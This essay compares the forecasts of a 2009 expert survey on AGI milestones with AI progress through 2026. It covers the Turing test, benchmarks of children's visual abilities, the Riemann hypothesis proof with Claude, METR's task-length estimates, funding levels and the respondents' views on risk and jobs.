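A pass in 2025 came fifteen years before the median forecast for a 50% chance, but this doesn't prove that the forecasts were badly calibrated. The median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance, and a straight line between them gives 20% by 2025. Well-calibrated forecasts of 20% should come true one time in five, and this may have been one of those times. If only the Finnish test of May 2026 counts, the figure is 22%. The other three milestones aren't independent checks on calibration, because anything that speeds up AI in general brings all of them forward.

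### Third-grade level

By 2023, language models could pass exams meant for much older students, so they had reached the exam version of this milestone several years before the median date of 2030. This happened much as one respondent had thought it might, through progress in language processing and without anyone building the equivalent of a child.

It is harder to measure how far AI still is from a child's abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

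Models would score higher on ordinary schoolwork, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped the models much less on these than on text questions.

Other tests from late 2026 support the same conclusion. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested basic visual abilities. On 61.8% of its counting questions, eight models all failed in each of three attempts. This was before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested intuitive judgements about pictures, such as whether someone could reach an object. Misperceiving what was visible caused 53% of failures, missing what the picture implied caused 41%, and faulty abstract reasoning caused only 5%.

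These results don't include scores for eight-year-olds, so they can't show exactly where a child would beat a machine. But a third-grader who can count mugs can usually still count them after someone rearranges them. Under the magazine article's broader wording of the milestone, the best models do better than a third-grader in most school subjects and probably worse at some skills that schools don't test.

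### Nobel-quality science

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Baum and the Goertzels had used the same problem to illustrate why nobody can predict when an insight will come.

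A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had eluded mathematicians since 1859, is surely Nobel-quality work, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Whether it meets the milestone depends on how much human help is allowed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

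A young researcher who solves a great problem after a senior colleague suggests the approach still deserves much of the credit. By that standard, Claude reached the milestone nineteen years before the median date. Someone who expected the AI to find its own problem and plan its own approach would disagree, because mathematicians had chosen this problem long ago and one of them guided the early work.

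The case is weaker in the natural sciences. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Their work was literally Nobel-quality science, but AlphaFold2 does little beyond predicting these shapes, so it is the narrow kind of AI that the AGI-09 organisers wanted to get away from.

Claude is much more general, but its findings in biology are less certain. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that nobody yet knew what the system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University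 of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

The two fields differ partly because a computer can check a proof in full, whereas biologists need laboratory work to find out how much a discovery matters. Even great discoveries in biology by an AI could therefore go unrecognized for years.

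### Superhuman intelligence

AI now outscores ordinary adults on most written tests. The SimpleBench team designed its set of more than 200 everyday reasoning questions to be an exception, and nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The team's website used to state that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has since crossed that statement out.

AI is also ahead on some visual tasks, despite its trouble with counting. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions such as which objects are closer, while people correctly answered 87.2%. On questions about whether things lie within a given distance, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so these comparisons are rough.

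METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated this length at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

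The model fails as often as it succeeds on 27-hour tasks, so 27 hours isn't the point up to which AI outdoes people. The tasks are also mostly software, where a program can often check the answer, and success there doesn't necessarily carry over to running a school or settling a dispute. AI in 2026 therefore falls short of Bostrom's all-round standard for superintelligence. The nine respondents who said "never" could still be right, as could the five who expected superhuman AI within twenty years, or by 2029.

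### The order in which they fell

On the easier readings, the milestones were reached in the order of the 2009 medians: the exam, the Turing test, then prize-worthy science. On harder readings, science came before a child's full range of abilities, since AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis but still can't reliably count the objects in a picture. Science may also have come before passing an hour-long Turing test with expert judges. AI probably beat ordinary adults at most written tests before it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Counting that as "superhuman" would contradict the one thing the group agreed on, but few of them can have meant something so modest by the word.

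Some respondents thought Nobel-level science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its strengths to pass the test. They were partly right. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators who cited a partner's lack of knowledge tended to judge correctly whether the partner was a human or a machine. One explained that the partner did not know "something that any AI should know". GPT-4.5 also failed against the students until it was given a persona.

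A machine needed only a set of written instructions to hide that it was a machine. It also didn't need the abilities of a Nobel laureate to pass a short Turing test, since LLaMa-3.1 passed one and nobody credits it with a great discovery.

### Funding and technical approach

Most respondents doubted that massive funding would help much. According to AI Impacts, their predicted dates moved by only a few years when they imagined up to $100 billion a year in extra money. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people. Several feared that so much money would slow the field down, with scholars turning to "making money and administration", as one put it in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* They preferred modest grants to many groups, and cited the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was well funded but built around a single approach.

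Technology companies now spend far more than the amount considered in the questionnaire. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Not all of it is for AI, and many of the new data centres will serve customers instead of researchers, so the total isn't directly comparable with a research budget.

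Even so, the respondents seem to have underestimated the importance of money. Companies make today's models by training very large neural networks with enormous amounts of computing power, which no small group could afford on a modest grant. The respondents were closer to right about the importance of breakthroughs. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Spending was then far below its present level, and companies learned how far the design could go by later spending much more on it.

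The 2040 median for the Turing test assumed that funding would continue as it was in 2009, before the boom. It is fairer to judge the survey by its dates for massive funding, but those were only a few years different and still look late for the five-minute test.

The experts' technical preferences have held up less well. Baum and colleagues reported that a majority favoured an integrative design combining several techniques. No single technique had more than a few supporters, and probability theory had the most. The list also included formal neural networks, and large neural networks have since reached the milestones.

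Today's most capable agents are integrative, as a defender of integrative designs could point out. They combine a network with web search, programs that run code and, in mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean. But the language model contributes far more than the other parts. It can pass a short Turing test and answer nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' questions without tools, while the tools can do neither without the model. In 2009 an integrative design usually meant that logic, learning and other techniques would handle the reasoning together, whereas in a modern agent the network does most of the reasoning and controls the use of the other parts.

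Most respondents also thought that robotics was probably unnecessary for AGI, while a few considered it the right path. The majority view has held up better so far, since the systems that passed the Turing test had no bodies.

### Risk and jobs

Respondents estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test were built by an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four put the chance above 60% for all three builders. Only four gave the same estimate for each builder. GPT-4.5, built by a private company, was the first to pass, although LLaMa-3.1, which Meta lets people download, passed in the same experiment. Neither model is general enough to be a clear case of AGI, so it is too early to judge these estimates.

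It is also too early to judge the boldest economic forecast. One respondent predicted that in thirty years, by about 2039, computers would probably be able to do virtually all the intellectual work of trained people "for pennies an hour", and that AGI would eliminate almost all decently paid jobs. METR's results make the first part much more plausible for programmers than it was in 2009. Doctors and lawyers are a harder case, because their mistakes can be serious and difficult to spot. As Kelly and colleagues point out, people can hand over critical work only if they are confident that a model will do it without failures, and the best models still get some questions about coffee mugs wrong.
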